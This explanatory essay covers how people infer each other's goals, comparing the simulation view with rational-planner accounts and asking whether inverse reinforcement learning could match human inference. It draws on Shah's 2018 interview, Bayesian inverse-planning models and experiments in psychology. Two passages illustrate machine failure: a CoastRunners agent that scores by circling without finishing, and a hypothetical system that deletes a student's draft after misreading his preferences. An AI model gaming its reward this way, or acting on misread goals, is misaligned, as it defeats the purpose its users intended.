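# Why people infer each other's goals well, and whether inverse reinforcement learning could do the same

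## The three claims and the ideas they rest on

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does, says or chooses. It is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and to predict their behaviour from these. People infer goals constantly and seldom notice. Psychologists have studied how they do this, and since the late 1990s computer scientists have worked on methods, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), that would let a machine do the same.

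Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and starts to run the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going. She may have just finished an errand that nobody watching knew about, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. Or she may be moving erratically towards the place she was heading for all along. She might also want exercise, or want to shake off a pursuer, or simply want to reach a particular spot on the pavement. Countless goals like these fit what she did. Yet if bystanders saw her pat her pockets just before she turned, most would conclude that she had left something behind. Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because a few seconds of movement do not determine the answer, so anyone who reaches one must already have a good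 deal of knowledge. The puzzle is what that knowledge consists of and whether a machine could have it too.

Rohin Shah proposed an answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview published on 18 December 2018. Shah was then a fifth-year PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and he had been trying to build IRL algorithms that allow for human biases, with results he described as somewhere in the middle, "maybe more on the negative side". The host, Lucas Perry, asked him how people succeed every day at something the algorithms find so hard. In the course of his reply and the discussion that followed, Shah made three claims:

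1. People infer one another's goals well because each can model the other as a planner much like himself.
2. IRL algorithms do badly at present, but it is reasonable to expect that they could in time match people.
3. Even if they did, nobody should take the utility function they inferred and optimise it into the far future.

Shah made these claims in conversation and held some more firmly than others. He said he thinks people use themselves as the model, and he defended the prospects of IRL mainly by saying that present failure does not rule out later success. He was much surer about the far future, and called the matter "settled". Someone could also accept one claim and reject another. For example, they could agree that people succeed by drawing on their own minds, but conclude that machines will never catch up because they have no such mind to draw on.

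### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The vocabulary of all three claims comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* is a numerical score for states or actions that stands for what an agent wants in a task. For chess it is short: Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A *policy* is a full description of what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. Between the two sits the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including its mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation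 as

p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. (A planner also needs some picture of the world in which the agent acts. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that fixed and leave it out of the formula.) A grandmaster and a beginner who both want to win have the same R and very different p, and so they play differently. The trouble is that differences in p and R can also cancel out. A beginner who is trying hard to win and a strong player who is letting a child beat him may make exactly the same moves.

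A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of whole outcomes or futures, which in this debate is meant to be maximised with no time limit. Researchers often use "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably, as Shah does at several points in the interview. But the difference matters a great deal for his warning about the far future, because a utility function has to rank states of the world that no one has yet imagined, while a reward function for writing a paper only has to cover that task.

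A planner takes a reward function and produces a policy. IRL works backwards, from observed behaviour to the reward function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Andrew Ng and Russell gave it its first full treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The word "optimal" fixes the planner in advance, because whatever the agent does is assumed to be the best way to get what it wants. Even so, Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, since it makes all of them equally good. They therefore added rules of thumb for picking a reward function under which the observed policy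 beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) and Rawat and Rust's survey of August 2026 both still describe IRL as resting on the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. Economists independently developed a similar approach called dynamic discrete choice, a family of methods for estimating preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust trace how it came to share most of its mathematics with IRL. The psychological counterpart is what Baker and colleagues call inverse planning, the theory that people infer goals by asking which goal would make a roughly rational planner act as observed.

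Baker and colleagues, like many IRL researchers, run the inference backwards with Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a goal after watching someone is proportional to how probable the goal was beforehand, multiplied by how probable the observed behaviour would be if the person had that goal. In symbols, with b for the behaviour,

P(R | b) = P(b | R) × P(R) / P(b)

where P(b), the overall probability of the behaviour, is the sum of P(b | R′) × P(R′) over every goal R′ that the observer considers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. P(R) is where background knowledge about people comes in, for instance that few of them care about particular paving stones. The planner comes in through P(b | R), because nobody can say how probable an action is for a person with a given goal without some idea of how that person gets from goals to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann make this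 point formally, and it is the first step towards their theorem that behaviour alone, with no assumption about the planner, does not narrow down the reward function at all.

### The student who misses a deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. What we infer the student wanted depends heavily on the planner we assume.

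A perfect planner who wanted to meet a feasible deadline would have met it, so an observer who assumes perfect planning must conclude that this student wanted to miss it, or wanted to lose sleep chasing it and then miss it. An observer who knows about the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, would infer that the student wanted to finish on time but misjudged how long the work would take.

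To illustrate Bayes' rule with invented figures, suppose the observer starts out 99% sure that the student wants to meet deadlines and gives a 1% chance to the student wanting to miss them. Suppose also that a student who wants to miss a deadline always does. The table gives three values for the chance that a student who wants to finish on time fails to, and treats each missed deadline as independent of the others.

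| What the observer assumes about the planner | Chance that a willing student misses | Belief that the student wants to miss, after one missed deadline | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Good, with occasional random slips | 5% | 17% | 99% |
| Prone to underestimate the work | 40% | 2% | 14% |

In the top row, the observer's initial 99% confidence makes no difference, because a theory that gives an event no chance of happening is ruled out once the event happens. The middle row uses a crude form of noisy rationality, the assumption that better actions are more probable but never certain, which is the usual remedy in IRL. It handles a single lapse but fails badly when the lapse recurs. Shah later explained why when Filan (2020) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. If a person makes the same mistake every time, a noisily rational model has to treat it as a coin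 that keeps coming up tails, so it becomes more plausible that the person likes the result.

Raising the random error rate in the middle row to 40% would make the arithmetic match the bottom row, but the errors would still have no direction. To help the student, an observer has to know whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer cannot work this out from knowing only that the student errs.

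An observer who assumes the wrong bias can also infer the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine one who attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to weigh immediate rewards far too heavily against later ones. That observer might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A machine that acted on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

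### Why anyone wants a machine to do this

Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), describes the basic plan in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions as it goes. The plan appeals to him partly because people can start now, since systems that watch a user and then help are already useful.

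The alternative is to write the preferences down, and this goes wrong even in small settings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course. Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver balances many considerations and would struggle to put the exact trade-offs into a formula. Shah's example in the interview was a household robot. Its owner doesn't want it to break the vases, but also has a very large number of other preferences that nobody would think to list, which the robot wouldn't need listed if it could learn them by watching.

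In imitation learning, a system learns the policy directly, without modelling what the policy is for, and in many tasks that is enough. But a system that copied the student perfectly would miss deadlines too. Shah makes the general point in his post *What is ambitious value learning?*, where he argues that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that knew what people were trying to achieve might achieve more of it.

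Knowing the goal also helps when circumstances change, and Rawat and Rust give a good example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the rate much, so past behaviour alone gives little idea of how Danes would respond to a large cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners want and computed what people with those wants would do under tax rates Denmark had never tried. The largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of relies on similar reasoning. Researchers working with Google Maps fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, inferred how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and used the result to recommend routes. They reported an improvement of 16 to 24% in route quality worldwide.

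If the observer assumes that people already plan perfectly, inferring their reward function runs into the same limit as copying their behaviour. As Shah explained to Perry, the person's own behaviour will already maximise the inferred reward function, so a machine that optimises it will reproduce that behaviour. This is a little too strong, since a machine with more options than the person, or one working in a new setting, could still score higher on the same reward function. In the student's case, however, that function would reward missing deadlines, so the machine would only be better at missing them. This limit was acceptable to Abbeel and Ng, who wanted a learner that performs about as well as the expert. They showed that their algorithm achieves this even though it may never recover the expert's true reward function. For a machine to do better than the person it learns from, it has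 to distinguish the person's goals from their mistakes.

The most far-reaching version of this hope is ambitious value learning, the attempt to infer a utility function that would be safe to maximise in all circumstances. Shah entered the field with roughly that aim about 15 months before the interview. He began working on human biases because he expected a superintelligent system to maximise some utility function, and it seemed important to give it the right one. By December 2018 he had moved away from this aim "quite strongly", though he still thought IRL was a good tool for getting decent behaviour from machines in the short term.

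## The view that people use their own mind as the model

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah told Perry that people have an advantage in inferring each other's goals because they are alike. He described an observer who asks what their own goal would be if they were doing the same thing in the other person's situation. Shah thought the answer is usually about right because people share most of their ways of thinking, including their biases. In terms of planners and rewards, people use their self-models as a "drop-in approximation of the other person's planner".

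This is a version of the simulation view, the theory that people infer goals by running their own decision process as if they were the other person. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* credits Gordon with proposing it in 1986. The philosophers Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman also helped develop it. Its traditional rival is the "theory-theory", which holds that people understand minds by applying general knowledge about them. That knowledge might be innate rules or learned causal and probabilistic reasoning.

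Suppose you want to know what someone else's calculator will display for a difficult sum. You could work out the result from its circuit diagram, or you could type the sum into your own calculator. Typing it in requires no knowledge of circuits, but it only gives the right prediction if the two calculators work the same way.

### How the simulation would run

Take the woman who stops in the street, pats her pockets and runs back the way she came. If the simulation view is right, a bystander might conclude that she has left something behind by going through roughly these steps:

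1. He imagines being on that street, with what she can see and what she probably knows.
2. He supposes a desire, such as wanting some exercise, and lets his own decision process run on it. He finds that he would simply have started running.
3. He compares this with what she did. Patting her pockets doesn't fit.
4. He supposes something else. If he had wanted his phone and had just noticed that it was missing, he would have checked his pockets and then hurried back. That matches, so he settles on it until she does something that doesn't.

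None of this needs to be conscious. The comparison in the third step does the same job as Bayes' rule, since the bystander assesses how likely her behaviour would be under each goal. The view is distinctive because he runs his own planner and so never has to describe one.

The student who misses a deadline shows how useful this could be. To judge the student fairly, an observer has to allow for the planning fallacy. A psychologist could write down some of what is known about that error, such as its usual size and the tasks that bring it on. But an observer who makes the same error could do without that knowledge. He imagines wanting to finish, planning as he normally would, and ending up late. His simulation reproduces the student's error because he shares it. However, someone who calmly pictures a deadline may instead picture himself starting in good time, and then the simulation leaves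 out the bias it needed to reproduce.

Simulation could also explain a puzzle in Shah's post *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. An agent that always does the best thing for its goal behaves exactly like one that always does the worst thing for the opposite goal. Observation alone cannot distinguish them, yet people seem to have no difficulty. Shah suggested that people may have built-in priors about how behaviour relates to preferences. A commenter on the post offered a more specific hypothesis, that we "simulate" other people on very similar hardware and with a fairly similar mind. This acts as a strong implicit prior. If people can only run their own planner, and it does not systematically work against their goals, they never consider that someone else might be doing the worst thing for the opposite goal.

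Another commenter doubted that people can do this at all. If someone told him that one business owner was maximising profit and another was "anti-optimising" for negative profit, he wouldn't expect to be able to tell which was which. Someone in the thread replied that he should disbelieve the claim, because people generally pursue things they want. Both could be right, since observers may settle on one explanation without weighing it against the other.

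Someone in the same thread wondered whether people are born with this prior. The Cambridge and Oxford Brookes review describes a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins in which environment accounted for more of the variation in theory of mind than genes did. Children with siblings at home also did better than only children. But these findings concern differences between children, so they would not reveal a prior that every child shares.

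### Similar thinking or similar values

Perry took Shah to mean that people succeed when they can assume the other person has similar values. Shah corrected him, saying that they assume the other person thinks similarly. Shah said he is not much of a dancer, but when he sees someone doing a lot of hip-hop, he can easily conclude that they like it, because he knows that he does things he likes. The observer assumes the other person's planner is like his own and infers their reward function from what they do.

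This correction is hard to reconcile with Shah's own evidence. To show that inference gets worse when people are less alike, he said that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see society and family expectations, and that people from another culture might have significantly different values. If observers assume only that others think as they do, different values should not make inference harder.

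The two may be compatible, because an observer's values can affect which goals he considers even if he copies only his own planner to model someone else. He can only test a desire that occurs to him, and he will probably start with desires he has had or has met in people around him. An American who never considers that a man might choose a job to satisfy his uncles will not simulate that motive, however well it would explain the choice.

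An observer can also project his beliefs about the situation onto another person, for example by forgetting that she doesn't know something he knows. Most experiments on projection concern beliefs or preferences, so they bear only indirectly on Shah's claim about planners.

### When projecting one's own answer works

People tend to assume that others share their attitudes and preferences. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, but it can be a sensible way to guess. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a share *s* of the population gives the commoner one. Someone who always predicts that a stranger will answer as he would himself is right whenever the two agree. For two people picked at random, the chance of that is

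s² + (1 − s)²

which is never less than one half. The average hides a large difference between people, though:

| Share giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of a projector in the majority | Accuracy of a projector in the minority | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An observer who doesn't know how opinion divides can still learn something from his own answer. If he starts by treating every value of *s*, the share of people who prefer tea, as equally likely and then finds that he prefers tea, he should put the chance that the next person does too at two thirds. This is the average of *s*² (1/3) divided by the average of *s* (1/2). Someone who knows how opinion divides can do better by always predicting the more common answer.

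Married couples tend to have similar beliefs, so projecting one's own views onto a spouse can produce accurate predictions. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes an experiment that Hoch published in 1987, in which husbands and wives predicted each other's preferences. They would have been more accurate if they had projected their own views completely, because they corrected for differences that mostly did not exist.

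This supports the general idea that a person's own mind is a good source of information about similar minds. It supports Shah's version less strongly, because the couples would have gained by projecting their own preferences, and he says that people don't assume others share their preferences.

Projection also causes errors. Eyal and colleagues cite 2004 experiments by Epley and others as evidence that considering another perspective takes time, motivation and attention. When people lack any of these, they rely more on their own point of view. Psychologists describe this as egocentric anchoring, in which people start from their own view and then adjust, often by too little.

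Eyal and colleagues measured egocentrism with a story about a violin. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to the red one and rearranges the containers. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. They knew where the violin was and she didn't, so the probability they gave to the red container was the measure.

An observer who uses his own mind as a model would be prone to this kind of error, because his own knowledge is already part of the model and he has to keep it from affecting the result. But the errors do not prove that he is simulating. Someone who reasons from a theory of minds also has to fill in what Vicki believes, and might save effort by assuming that she knows what he knows.

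### How accurate people are, and whether trying harder helps

The puzzle that Perry put to Shah assumes that people infer each other's goals well, but how well they do depends a great deal on the task. In one test that Eyal and colleagues used, participants look at 24 photographs of faces and say whether each person is happy, sad, angry or afraid. In one experiment, participants with no special instructions averaged about 19 correct answers, compared with about 6 expected from guessing. That is a good score, but the test offers only four answers and nobody in the photographs is trying to hide anything.

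Eyal and colleagues asked whether people become more accurate when they deliberately put themselves in someone else's place. Of 336 online workers who read about the planned experiments, 68% predicted that perspective taking would improve accuracy, and 16% predicted that it would reduce it.

The first 15 experiments, with 1,103 people, compared a group that received no special instructions with a group that read a standard instruction to adopt the perspective of the person in the picture or video, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person". The tests covered faces, body postures, photographs of the area around the eyes, real and fake smiles, and short videos of people lying or telling the truth.

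The perspective takers reported making more effort to see things from the other side, but they did slightly worse than the control group. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.40. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average member of the control group did better than about 60% of the perspective takers. The result was not very consistent across experiments. On the test of fake smiles, the perspective takers did significantly worse in one experiment and significantly better in another. It is safer to conclude that the instruction did not help than that it does harm.

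Nine further experiments used people who knew something about each other, including friends, spouses and strangers who had just had a conversation. Participants predicted things like which films or activities the other person would enjoy. Across the whole series, Eyal and colleagues found no consistent evidence that perspective taking improved accuracy. It made people rely less on their own view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

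This is weaker evidence against the simulation view than it might seem. If people simulate one another automatically, the control group was doing it too, and the instruction only added effort. A result from one of the extra conditions in the third experiment is harder for the view to explain. Eyal and colleagues asked some participants to consult their own feelings when judging the faces, which is close to asking them to use their own minds as the model. These participants did significantly worse than the control group. But this was a single small experiment, and the researchers did not find the extra conditions especially informative.

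In the final experiment, participants who learned about the other person's views through conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined them did not. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people perceive minds, similarly concludes that perspective taking probably improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that the most widely effective method is to get the other person's perspective directly instead of inferring it.

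This matters for Shah's first claim because people often tell each other what they want, complain when others get it wrong, and explain themselves afterwards. Some of the success that Perry asked about may come from these conversations. If so, comparing people with an algorithm that only watches behaviour would be unfair to the algorithm.

It is also hard to say how well people infer each other's goals outside the laboratory. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that research on theory of mind has concentrated on whether people have the ability, using tasks designed to bring it out under the most favourable conditions, and has neglected how well they use it.

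### Observers and the people unlike them

If people use themselves as the model, they should be worse at inferring the goals of people who are less like them. Shah said they are, though his only evidence was what he had seen of Americans and Indians. This prediction is the most testable part of his argument, and researchers have come closest to testing it by comparing autistic and non-autistic adults.

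Many of these studies use moving triangles. Heider and Simmel showed in 1944 that people readily attribute thoughts and intentions to simple moving shapes. In later versions, participants watch two triangles and describe what is happening between them, such as one surprising the other. Autistic participants have often given fewer or less fitting answers than others. Researchers took this as evidence of a deficit in theory of mind, although non-autistic experimenters had made the animations.

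In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) therefore asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make animations and then to interpret animations from both groups. Non-autistic adults identified the intended mental state better when another non-autistic person had made the animation, as Shah would expect. But the autistic adults did about equally well with both sets, according to the abstract. If similarity were all that mattered, they should have done better with animations by other autistic people.

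Familiarity may explain the difference. Non-autistic adults have spent their lives mostly among people who move as they do, so similarity and practice both help them with their own group's animations. Autistic adults have also spent their lives mostly among non-autistic people, so similarity helps them with autistic people's animations while practice helps them with non-autistic people's, and the two effects could cancel out. The non-autistic advantage might then come entirely from practice, with no simulation involved.

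Measuring how each person moves is a way to separate the two. The autistic participants in Edey and colleagues' study made jerkier movements, with more abrupt changes of speed. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* reports that observers' success depends partly on how closely their own movements resemble the animator's. This is harder to attribute to practice, because two observers can have seen much the same people and still move differently. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) discuss a possible mechanism, in which people learn to associate their own movements with their own states of mind and then use these associations to interpret other people's movements. This would be a kind of simulation, but it concerns how people move, which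 is very different from how they plan a career or miss a deadline.

Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 adults in the UK and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. Participants moved two triangles across a touchscreen and then interpreted one another's animations. In the UK, non-autistic adults again did worse with animations by autistic people. In Japan, the researchers found no such difference between the groups.

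Schuster and colleagues think this reflects the limits of the task outside Western countries. Japanese people may express their states of mind less through movement, so they may rely on other cues to interpret others. If so, the result does not refute the similarity argument, but it limits the evidence for it to places where people express their states of mind through movement. The differences also appeared for animations of plain actions with no mental state to identify, so the task may partly measure how well people read movement in general.

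Other research uses a version of the game of Telephone. One person hears a story and tells it to the next, who passes it on, and the researchers count the details that survive. In an earlier study of 72 people, Crompton and colleagues found that chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster. The study became well-known evidence that difficulties in communication come from a mismatch between people.

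The larger replication did not find this effect. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, preregistered their prediction and tested 311 people at three sites, in chains of up to six. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model with no effect of chain type by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for a factual passage. Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden the effect, since people in the same chain could also differ in age, gender and ethnicity. Younger autistic participants may also have been working hard to fit in.

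Retelling a story is a poor test of goal inference because the listener can succeed by remembering the words without working out what the teller wants. The replication therefore provides little direct evidence about Shah's prediction, and mainly removes a result that people might have cited to support it.

Evidence on culture, which was Shah's example, is thinner. Schuster and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Japanese and Caucasian adults interpreted triangle animations equally well, although activity in a brain region associated with theory of mind differed between them. The Caucasian participants were living in Japan, which may have reduced any difference in performance. Comparing the groups' performance also doesn't test whether Americans read Indians less well than they read other Americans. Some researchers also argue that people in more collectivist cultures explain behaviour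 more by social roles and norms, and less by individual mental states. An observer who explains a man's choice of job by what sons are expected to do may not be simulating the man's mind at all.

### Simple goals and hidden thoughts

Many of these results concern emotions, lies, tastes and states of mind. Working out what someone is trying to do right now is often much easier, and children can do it from an early age. The Cambridge and Oxford Brookes review describes an experiment by Liszkowski and colleagues in which infants of 12 to 18 months watched an adult write with a marker. The marker fell off the table without the adult noticing. When the adult began to look for it, the infants pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored other objects.

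Children generally begin to understand that someone holds a false belief later, at three or four, and this ability does not become stable until five or six. Some eye-tracking studies suggest that toddlers anticipate a mistaken person's actions by about age two, though researchers dispute how reliable such measures are. Adults still struggle to keep track of what one person thinks about another person's thoughts.

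Shah's remark that people infer goals all the time is consistent with the modest results of Eyal and colleagues, because someone can be nearly always right that a colleague is looking for her keys and often wrong about which film she would enjoy. The difference between these two skills makes it less clear what IRL would have to match. A robot that fetches dropped markers needs only the first, easier skill. Inferring everything a person cares about is much closer to predicting a spouse's preferences, where people are less reliable and gain little from imagining themselves in the other's place.

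Simulation is least needed in the easy cases. An infant who has never written anything can see that the adult wants the marker back. Shah can tell that a dancer likes hip-hop without being able to imagine what doing the dance is like. In both cases it would be enough to assume that people generally do things that get them what they want, and an observer could assume this about anyone, whether or not he based the assumption on his own mind.

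## The view that people assume a roughly rational planner

The assumption that people generally do things that get them what they want is often called the principle of rationality. As Baker and colleagues summarise it, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that we expect agents to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Dennett called this way of interpreting something the intentional stance.

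Someone playing chess against a computer can take this stance. She expects the program to capture an undefended queen because that helps it win. She doesn't need to know how the program searches for moves, and imagining herself as a chess program wouldn't help her predict them.

Observers may infer goals well because they apply a general principle of efficient action, which they could have been born with or learned by watching people. This is the main rival to Shah's explanation.

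### Infants and moving shapes

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra tested whether infants apply the principle. In experiments that began in the 1990s, they and their colleagues showed infants aged six to twelve months simple two-dimensional shapes moving towards a goal. The infants expected a shape to take the most efficient route available, even after the surroundings changed.

Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants start with a simpler version of Dennett's idea, which they called the teleological stance. It involves only the surroundings, the goal and the action, not the agent's beliefs. According to Baker and colleagues, infants who knew any two of these could infer the third. Suppose a circle is trying to reach a square. An infant who sees a wall between them can predict that the circle will go over it. An infant who sees the circle jump, but can't see what is in front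 of it, can infer that something is in the way.

An infant has little in common with a circle, which counts in favour of a general principle over simulation. But she might still be simulating the circle, using her own sense of which route would be easiest.

### Turning the principle into probabilities

In their work on inverse planning, Baker and colleagues made the principle precise enough to test. Their observer works back from actions to goals with Bayes' rule:

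P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. For the planner, which supplies P(actions | goal), Baker and colleagues used noisy rationality:

P(a | goal) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a and then heading for the goal as efficiently as possible, so it depends on the goal. The exponential is always positive, so even a bad action has some chance of being chosen. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action.

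Suppose a man is standing midway between two cafés, each two steps away, and each step has a reward of −1. If he wants the left café, a step left is worth −2 because he takes two steps in total. A step right is worth −4 because he would then have to walk three steps back. If he wants the right café, the two values are swapped. The observer thinks each café is equally likely to be his goal and sets β to 1. The man then steps left.

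P(step left | left café) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88

P(step left | right café) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12

Because the two cafés started out equally likely, the probability that he wants the left one is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

The answer depends on how reliable the observer takes the man to be. With β at 0.25 the same step would give 62%, and with β at 3 it would give 99.8%. The answer also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. If nine people in ten prefer the right café, one step left raises the probability of the left café from 10% to 45%, so the right one is still slightly more likely.

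A second step left would raise the original 88% to 98%. But if the man turned round and stepped right, the two steps would cancel out and the observer would be back at 50%. A human observer would probably think the man had changed his mind, and the formula can't represent this unless the list of possible goals includes goals that change.

### People watching aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues compared this kind of calculation with people's judgements in three experiments. They told participants they would watch members of an intelligent alien species, each shown as a small circle moving across a grid. In the first experiment, the alien was heading for one of three places marked A, B and C, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Sixteen participants watched 99 animations, each of which paused partway so that they could rate how likely each goal was.

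Participants took account of a route that the alien hadn't used. When the wall was solid, an alien that went round it could have been going to A or B. When the wall had a gap, participants who saw exactly the same movements thought B much less likely, because an alien going to B would have gone through the gap.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The third tested when people would infer a stop on the way. In it, 23 people watched an alien travel to its goal up to four times, then predicted which way it would go from a new starting place. Someone who makes a small detour on the way home one evening may just be wandering, but if she passes the same shop every evening, wherever she sets out from, she is probably going there on purpose.

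Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning, which differed in the goals they allowed, with a simple rule that took the goal to be whatever the alien had just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Goals that the model allows | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
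|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of inverse planning did very well in each experiment. But in the first, the simple rule did almost as well, because the alien's last move usually made its goal obvious. The evidence for inverse planning comes mainly from the minority of cases where the last move was ambiguous and the earlier path was not. In one such case, participants thought A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap. Under the simple rule, A and B were about equally likely.

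The first three rows all use the same noisily rational planner, yet the correlations run from −0.03 to 0.97. So besides assuming a rational planner, observers need a good idea of what sort of goals an agent might have, and the right idea varied between experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people work this out from the evidence too. In each experiment, the version that best matched people's judgements also best explained the aliens' movements as a whole.

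Inferring goals was easier in these experiments than it is in everyday life. Participants knew that the aliens were pursuing goals, and in the first two experiments the goals were marked on the screen. The researchers chose the value of β that best fit participants' answers, although a wide range of values fit nearly as well in the first and third experiments.

### Mistaken beliefs and other people's goals

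The maze models assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and round the corner of a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back and goes to the Korean one.

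Sixteen participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. These preferences and this belief explain everything he did, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation.

To reproduce this inference, the model has to follow the student's beliefs as he walks:

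P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with what the observer thought likely beforehand, including where the trucks might be. The next terms cover what the student can see from where he is standing, how seeing it changes his beliefs, and what he then does. The term for his actions again assumes noisy rationality, with a small penalty for each step he walks.

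Baker and colleagues tested this model against versions with parts removed. One version assumed that the student always knew which trucks were there. It could not explain the trip round the corner, because a student who knew the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to look for it. Another version assumed that walking took no effort, so it could not treat a long detour as a sign of a strong preference. A third model left out planning and used statistical links between movements and people's ratings, with 10 adjustable weights in one experiment and 48 in another. The researchers report that the full model captured people's judgements accurately in both experiments, and that the comparisons showed what each part contributed.

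Observers can use the same reasoning to learn facts about the world. If the student goes round the corner and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see the far spot can infer that a truck is there and that the student prefers it to the Korean one.

People also have goals that concern other people's goals. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues studied the simplest cases. A large agent and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent was trying to reach one of them. The large agent might also want to reach one of them, or it might want to help or hinder the small agent. It could help in ways that looked very different, such as pushing the small agent along, moving a boulder or getting out of the way.

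Ullman and colleagues gave all of these a single definition:

Reward for the large agent = ρ × (expected reward for the small agent) − cost of the large agent's action

If ρ is positive, the large agent gains when the small one does, so it helps, and if ρ is negative, it hinders. An observer using this definition has to work out both agents' goals at once, because he can't tell whether the large agent is helping without some idea of what the small one wants.

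Twenty adults judged 96 animations. Inverse planning correlated with their judgements at 0.83 overall, against 0.77 for a model built from ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance. The gap is small, and the cue-based model did slightly better for the flower and tree goals. Inverse planning had a clearer advantage for helping (0.86 against 0.67) and hindering (0.81 against 0.66). The cue-based model also transferred poorly, as its correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenes in which no boulder moved and tested it on scenes in which one did.

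People and the inverse planning model sometimes disagreed early in an animation. In one scene, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large agent came up, pushed it one step nearer and then left for the tree. People treated the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent hardly needed help and the large one could have saved itself the effort. People may have been relying on knowledge of helpfulness that the model's definition leaves out.

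### Ten-month-olds and the price of a goal

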